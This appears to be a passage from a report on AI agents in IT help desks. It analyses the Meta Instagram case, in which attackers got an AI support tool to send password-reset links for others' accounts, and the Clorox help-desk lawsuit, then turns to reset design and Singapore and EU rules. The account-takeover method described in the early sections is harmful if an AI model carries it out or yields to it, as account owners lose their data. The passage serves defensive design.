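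The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot to reset* instead blames the chatbot for treating whoever was typing as the account's owner. Meta's explanation is more specific and probably right about the mechanism, in which case a better language model would not have helped. But the tool "functioned as intended" only if the identity check doesn't count as part of it. Meta launched the tool and the check together and took more than six weeks to notice that the check didn't work.

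The accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. Intruders could have read private messages, dates of birth and contact details, though Meta says it doesn't know what they looked at. Tech Times' *Instagram Hackers Get Access to High-Profile Accounts Just By Asking Meta AI* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that owners who sought help had trouble getting past the automated support to reach a person. Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the misuse, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to fix the check before any relaunch.

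Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, kept the thieves out even after they had reset a password, because the faulty reset changed only the password. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram*, reported that the thieves got past two-factor authentication as well, but Meta's letter and a later correction by Engadget contradict him. Many staff support desks both reset passwords and replace lost second factors, so one missing check there could let a thief get past both.

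### Who is asking, and what that person may have

An agent can collect a request for access, but separate software must establish who is asking (authentication) and whether that person may have the change (authorisation). Suppose a manager logs in properly and asks the agent to reset the password of an employee who is on leave, because he needs a file from her account. The software has correctly identified him, but it should refuse the reset because the account isn't his. He may well be entitled to the file, which the desk can get for him another way.

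For most requests, the employee's login identifies them. When the accountant reported her VPN fault, for example, the agent took her name from the company chat. If she can't log in to anything, the agent has only a typed name, which anyone could have entered. Requests to restore access therefore need an identity check most, but the usual way of doing one is unavailable.

A company can build part of the check into the function that the agent calls. Meta's system took an e-mail address from the requester and failed to compare it with the stored one. A staff desk can avoid the need for this comparison by having the agent call `request_reset` with only an employee number. The reset software then looks up the stored contact details, so it cannot receive an address from the conversation.

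The company also has to test the check from the outside. Before every release, an automated test can request a reset for a dummy account under the wrong identity and block the release if the reset goes through. In daily use, software can count the reset links sent to contact details not on file. That count should always be zero, so a single such link is enough reason to shut the function down.

### A safe password reset for an employee

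Suppose the accountant forgets her password over a two-week holiday. A safe reset could work like this:

1. On her first day at work, she registered an authenticator app and a private phone number after HR had checked her passport. To change either one, she has to confirm with the other or come to the office. Without that rule, a thief could replace her phone number first and then request the reset.
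2. She opens the agent from the login page. It asks which account she can't open, creates a ticket and calls `request_reset`.
3. The reset software sends a request to her app, and she confirms it there, not in the chat. The model receives only "passed" or "failed". Even if somebody persuades it that an exception is justified, it has no way to grant one.
4. The software confirms that the account is hers and active, that security staff haven't frozen it, and that nobody has reset it in the past 24 hours.
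5. She chooses a new password on a company page. Neither the model nor a technician ever sees it.
6. The software notifies her private phone and her manager, with a button that freezes the account if she didn't make the request. A message to her work mailbox alone would be a poor warning, because a thief with her new password could delete it.
7. If her account had administrator rights, a second administrator would also have to approve the reset under his own login. Alternatively, the software could send the notice first and wait four working hours, so that the real owner could object. The delay is tolerable after a holiday but not during an outage at night, when the company needs a second person on call.
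8. If she has lost her phone and fails the check, the ticket goes to a technician. He calls her manager on the number in the staff directory, and she shows her identity card at an office or to the manager in person.

The technician's check has to be at least as strict as the software's, or a thief will fail the software's check on purpose to reach the technician. This makes the technician's check slow, but few people should need it. If 1,000 employees need a reset in a month and 3% fail the software's check, 30 cases at 20 minutes each take ten hours. An employee who works far from any office may lose a day. A help desk can reduce this lost time by having everyone register in advance a backup way to prove their identity.

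### Why a convincing request proves nothing

A model's confidence can't replace the identity check, even if it is well calibrated. Suppose that one reset request in 2,000 comes from an impostor, and that impostors write the same things employees do. The model can't tell them apart, so the best it can do is give every request a 0.9995 probability of being genuine. That score is accurate, but it is above the 0.999 threshold that the earlier cost formula gave for a $20,000 mistake, so the agent would approve every request, including those from impostors. At 10,000 resets a month, it would give impostors access to about five accounts.

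The rate of one in 2,000 also wouldn't last, because a desk that gives away passwords attracts thieves, whereas a faulty VPN article doesn't attract more VPN faults. SecurityWeek reports that criminals shared videos and instructions for the attack on Instagram. A score that matched last month's tickets could then be badly wrong within a day, even if the wording of the requests didn't change.

Courtesy, urgency and a plausible story are no better as evidence, because an impostor can fake all of them. Knowledge of the company is only slightly better. An employee's manager, department and staff number rarely change, are known to many colleagues and often appear in old e-mails. An intruder who has taken over one account can look them up before asking for access to the next.

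A model could still help by spotting suspicious requests, such as one that asks for a new password, phone number and second factor all at once. But it should only be able to add checks, because if it could also remove them, a thief could try to talk it into doing so.

### Only the permissions the task needs

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. To help with a forgotten password, the agent has to start a reset and see whether it succeeded. It doesn't need to read passwords, change contact details, remove a second factor or add anyone to a group. The reset software needs more permissions, but it doesn't need any over administrator accounts if a different service handles those.

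Each of an agent's permissions should be narrow, even if it has only a few. Sending reset links was a legitimate use of Meta's tool, but the damage occurred because the tool could send a link for any account to an address that had no connection with it. Permission to send a link only "to the contact method on file" would have covered every legitimate use. Similarly, once software has identified the accountant, her session should be able to change only her own account.

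The access rights of the accounts that the agent restores matter too. In Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Rom Carmel, who runs the access-control company Apono, argues for "eliminating standing access" and granting extra rights only for the short periods when someone needs them. His company sells software for this, but the reasoning is sound. A thief who gets into an administrator's account while it has no extra rights has to pass another check to do serious damage.

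### When people give the password away

A lawsuit by Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, gives good reason to doubt The Next Web's claim that a human support worker would have verified the requester's identity. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT services company that ran its staff help desk, over the help desk's work. The account that follows is Clorox's.

Under the desk's rules, staff had to send anyone who needed a reset to MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, staff had to ask for the caller's MyID user name and manager's name, and afterwards e-mail both the employee and the manager. According to CPO Magazine, Clorox says Cognizant recorded in its notes that its staff were "educated" on this procedure in February 2023.

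On 11 August 2023, a caller pretending to be an employee got new passwords without answering any of these questions. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes repeated calls that day in which staff also reset the second factor twice and changed the phone number for text-message codes. Nobody sent the required e-mails. The intruder used the account to learn about the company, then got resets for an IT security employee whose account had privileged access.

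Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, including about $50 million for repairs, with most of the rest due to products it couldn't ship, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it performed these reasonably, and that it didn't manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Maxie Reynolds, a security expert not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would need the full call transcripts.

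No court has yet ruled on the facts in the published accounts of the case. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of its suit against Cognizant go ahead. The law firm Hunton's note on the ruling, *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, adds that the court treated password and second-factor resets as critical security functions rather than minor administrative work. A company that buys a support agent should expect a similar argument with its vendor and settle in the contract who pays for a wrong reset.

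The fallback procedure might not have stopped a prepared caller even if the staff had followed it. The manager's name is easy to find, and the intruder was already inside the network by the time of the calls about the second employee. The e-mail to the manager was probably the better safeguard, because it would have reached somebody the caller didn't control.

| | Meta's assistant | Clorox's help desk, as alleged |
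|---|---|---|
| Accounts taken over | Up to 20,225 | Two employees' accounts described in detail |
| Time to discovery | 44 days from the listed start | About three hours |
| Known loss | No published figure | $380 million claimed |
| Evidence | Records of resets, which may include some by real owners | Recordings of the calls |
| Immediate remedy | Switch off one tool | Correct the conduct of each person on the desk |

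The number of accounts is a poor guide to the damage, since two Clorox accounts may have cost far more than most of the Instagram accounts put together. An IT support agent without a working identity check could give away accounts as valuable as Clorox's at the speed of Meta's tool. At five minutes a call, technicians would have needed nearly 1,700 hours on the phone to reset 20,225 passwords.

People and software also fail differently. If technicians skip the check on 5% of calls, independently of one another, a thief who calls 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95^20). A working software check refuses all 20 attempts, but a broken one may accept them all. Software is therefore safer than technicians if the company tests it, but relying on an untested check is dangerous.

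Software also made the cleanup at Meta faster, because the company could cancel every outstanding link on the same day. But Meta couldn't reliably tell thieves from owners in its records, because the system had never verified who was making each request. Clorox's recordings preserve what each caller said, but someone has to listen to them. Neither kind of record prevented the harm, though an automatic alert on the third reset of one account in a day might have done so at Clorox, regardless of who answered the phone.

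The failures of human help desks are a good reason to make technicians use the same identity check as the agent. At Clorox, staff could allegedly bypass MyID because they could reset passwords themselves. If a technician's reset button works only after the caller passes verification in the software, the caller can't persuade the technician to skip the check. For an employee who can't pass, such as the accountant without her phone, a second technician should have to confirm the evidence before the button works.

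## Singapore's framework and the EU AI Act applied to a help desk

Companies don't have to invent every control themselves, such as having a second technician confirm a caller's identity. Singapore's government has published advice on AI agents, and the European Union has a binding law on AI systems in general. Singapore advises strict control of requests for administrator rights because of the damage they could do, but the EU law imposes no more duties for them than for a question about a printer.

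### The two texts

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The digital ministry (MDDI) presents it as guidance in its launch statement of 22 January, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5, which takes account of comments from more than 60 companies, followed on 20 May and was updated on 5 June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

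The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. Most duties fall on either "providers" or "deployers". The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), explains these terms as developers and users. The user here is the company that runs the agent, not the employee who types a question. A company that builds its own support agent is both provider and deployer.

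### What Singapore advises

IMDA starts by advising a company to consider how much damage an agent's mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and how freely the agent chooses its steps. The company should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforce those limits with access controls instead of written instructions. IMDA gives the example of separating the IT help desk agent from the HR self-service agent.

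IMDA also advises that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This is awkward for a help desk, because people ask for help with things they can't do themselves. But IMDA accepts permissions based on the agent's role, so an agent could still restart the audio service for an employee who isn't allowed to restart it.

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Leaders decide what the agent may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor it, security teams protect it from attack, and users follow the rules and report faults. The listed duties don't include keeping the agent's documents correct, so a help desk has to add the article owner itself.

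The omission is strange because one of IMDA's own case studies shows the damage outdated documents can do. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The agent gave inaccurate answers when its knowledge base held expired versions of a document, and also when it copied from an old questionnaire based on documents that had since expired. Deleting the expired documents would not have fixed the second problem. The company labelled its material by version and expiry date, and software now filters out documents that aren't current.

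People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and anything unusual, such as the agent opening a database it doesn't normally use. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for high-risk actions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

The company should also check its reviewers by tracking how long they take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. IMDA warns that a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping caused by automation bias. But the rate is hard to interpret by itself. Reviewers would reject 2% of proposals if 2% were wrong and they caught them all, but also if 10% were wrong and they caught one in five. To tell these cases apart, the help desk needs to plant errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

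Before launch, the company should test whether the agent completes its tasks, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs and permissions. IMDA then advises a gradual rollout, alerts for events such as repeated failed tool calls, and a review whenever there is a significant change, which for a help desk should include a new VPN certificate. Employees should know what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they remain responsible for.

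### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

The framework includes one example from IT support. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its ServiceNow ticketing system with its own agent. The company scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
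|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | The agent, once the requester confirms; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses, and an engineer must approve the fix |
| 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | People only |

This is Dayos's own account, and it gives no error rates. The company justifies fully automating the first group by saying that every action is reversible, but a password reset that goes to a thief is not, as the Instagram takeovers showed. The company can change the password again, but it can't undo what the thief has read. The requester's confirmation doesn't help either, because a thief would confirm.

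The categories also overlap. A request for administrator rights is both an access request, which the agent handles alone, and a permission modification, which it must not handle. A desk should sort tickets by what the change would let someone do rather than by the name of the request, which is too easy to get wrong.

### When a support agent becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose. The two high-risk categories are AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III, which include some in employment, education and critical infrastructure. Helping employees with printers and VPNs isn't among the uses in Annex III.

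The European Union also clarified in 2026 that software used only for "user assistance", efficiency or convenience isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that helps a water company's staff with their e-mail is therefore outside the high-risk rules, but one that can restart the computers controlling the pumps might not be.

Employment uses are the more likely reason for a help desk's AI system to be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers systems meant to evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, and those that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits.

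| Use of the agent | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Explains how to print on both sides | Not high-risk |
| Sends VPN tickets to the network team | Not high-risk |
| Sends angry employees to the technician it rates as most patient | High-risk, because it allocates work by a personal trait |
| Ranks technicians by their tickets for the annual appraisal | High-risk, because it evaluates performance |
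| Reports employees who ask too many basic questions to their managers | High-risk, for the same reason |

Sending a database ticket to a technician with a database qualification is harder to classify, since a qualification isn't clearly a personal trait. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Ranking technicians is profiling, because the software uses personal data to evaluate their work.

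A company can also cross this line after buying the agent. If the head of support starts using it to rate technicians, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a developer's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers will probably put that condition in every contract, and the company would then have to meet a developer's duties without the supplier's help.

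The EU AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI agent that answers support calls therefore must not score how angry an employee sounds, whatever safeguards the company adds.

### Oversight, deployers' duties and disclosure

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve every action. For the tool that ranks technicians, the head of support would need to be able to see which tickets produced a low rank, correct the rank if the tickets were unusually difficult, and switch the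 ranking off.

Article 26 covers companies that use high-risk systems. They must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must monitor the systems, suspend any that present a serious risk, and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

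Article 50 also applies to ordinary support agents. Providers must design any system that deals directly with people so that they know by the first interaction at the latest that it is AI, unless this is obvious. A chat window labelled "AI assistant" is probably enough. An agent that sends its own replies under a technician's name would break the rule. If the technician reads each draft and decides to send it, the employee is arguably dealing with the technician. Disclosure doesn't make an answer safer to follow, since the reply that led to Meta's data exposure had a footer identifying it as automated.

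The amendment left the wording of these duties unchanged but moved several dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
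| Oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 14 and 26) for Annex III uses, including employment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The weaker version of Article 4 requires companies to help their staff develop AI literacy, but not to guarantee any individual's level. For a help desk, a short course on when to doubt the AI agent might be enough.

A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules take effect comes under them only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union explains that if one unit was lawfully sold before the rules took effect, later units of the same model are exempt too. A private employer could therefore apparently buy an unchanged ranking tool in 2028 and have none of the Article 26 duties.

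### A printer question and a request for administrator rights

Suppose an employee asks how to print on both sides of the paper, and a developer asks for administrator rights on his laptop so he can install a database program.

| | Printer settings | Administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's advice | Let the agent answer from approved documents, and monitor the results | Require human approval, grant the fewest rights for a limited time, and refuse if nobody can approve |
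| AI Act | Tell the employee that the agent is AI, and support staff's AI literacy | The same |
| Further duties in December 2027 | None | None, unless the agent decides by evaluating the developer's behaviour |

The second request could give an intruder control of the laptop, but the AI Act treats both requests the same way because they are ordinary technical support. This is defensible because the law is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and companies already have strong reasons to protect their own computers. EU data protection law also requires them to secure personal data. But a company that reads only the AI Act could conclude that its agent may grant administrator rights freely.

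Following Singapore's advice, the agent would ask the developer which program he needs and for how long. His manager would confirm that the work requires it, and a technician would check whether someone could install the program for him instead. If not, separate software would grant him administrator rights for perhaps four hours and then remove them. The manager's approval alone isn't enough, because IMDA wants reviewers with the expertise to judge the action, and many managers don't know what a database program does with administrator rights.

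### Who answers for a mistake

The company is responsible to outsiders for both outcomes. Suppose the printer article names a print queue that now belongs to a printer in the reception area, and a list of salaries is printed there. A data protection authority would pursue the company, which couldn't avoid liability by naming the employee who owned the article.

Inside the company, responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the mistake. Neither text settles this for a help desk, but IMDA's advice to define each party's duties in advance leads to something like this:

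| | Wrong printer answer | Wrong grant of administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Article owner | Responsible if someone told him about the move and he left the article unchanged | Responsible only if the article on who may have such rights was wrong |
| Team that runs the agent | Responsible if the owner withdrew the article but the index kept it | Responsible if the agent could grant rights without approval, or if the approval request hid their extent |
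| Approving manager | Not involved | Responsible for confirming a need that didn't exist, but not for a technical risk she couldn't judge |
| Supplier | Responsible under the contract if its search ignored the article's expiry date | Responsible under the contract if its product skipped the approval step |

The supplier's obligations depend heavily on the contract, because the AI Act gives the buyer of an ordinary support agent little protection. IMDA recommends agreeing on security and performance in advance and asking for logs of the agent's tool calls. Without those logs, the company may be unable to tell whether an error came from its own knowledge-base article or the supplier's search. If a supplier refuses these terms, the company should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

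The authority that handles a breach of the AI Act depends on who made the agent. The EU's AI Office generally supervises suppliers that developed both the agent and the model behind it. National authorities supervise most other suppliers and companies that only use an agent.

### What the organisation has to decide

Neither text sets a maximum error rate for a support agent, a number of sessions to review or an age at which an article expires. The AI Act requires even high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy, but gives no figure. Users of those systems must ensure that the input data they control is relevant, but relevant articles can still be out of date.

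A help desk that audits ten sessions and one that audits 300 can both claim to follow IMDA's advice. If all the audited sessions are clean, the desk that checked 300 can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%, while the desk that checked ten can be equally confident only that its rate is below about 26%.

There are good reasons not to put such numbers in a law. A single error limit would be too strict for printer questions or too lax for disk encryption, because a wrong answer about encryption can do far more harm. Companies would also argue about what counts as an error, just as vendors define deflection to suit themselves. And laws are slow to correct. IMDA revised its framework after four months, while the European Union had to delay its rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

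The case for firmer requirements is that a company that sets its own targets also judges whether it has met them. It saves money by reviewing fewer sessions, and its employees can't choose a different help desk. An auditor can check whether a company reviewed 300 sessions, but not whether its oversight was "meaningful". Vendors' success figures would also be easier to compare if everyone had to measure the same thing.

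A law could require companies to publish numbers without prescribing what those numbers must be. The AI Act already does this for high-risk systems, whose providers must state how accurate they are. A company could likewise tell its staff every quarter how many sessions it reviewed, how many errors it found and what share of its articles were past their review date. Reviewing 300 sessions would take about 50 hours, a modest amount of work for a large desk. A firm with 200 requests a quarter wouldn't have 300 sessions to review, so it should be free to review fewer and say so.

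Fixed rules make more sense for the few actions that nobody can fully undo. At a company of any size, software outside the model should check identity before a password reset, and a person should approve any grant of administrator rights. A company can apply both rules without knowing the agent's error rate, and an auditor could test them in an afternoon.
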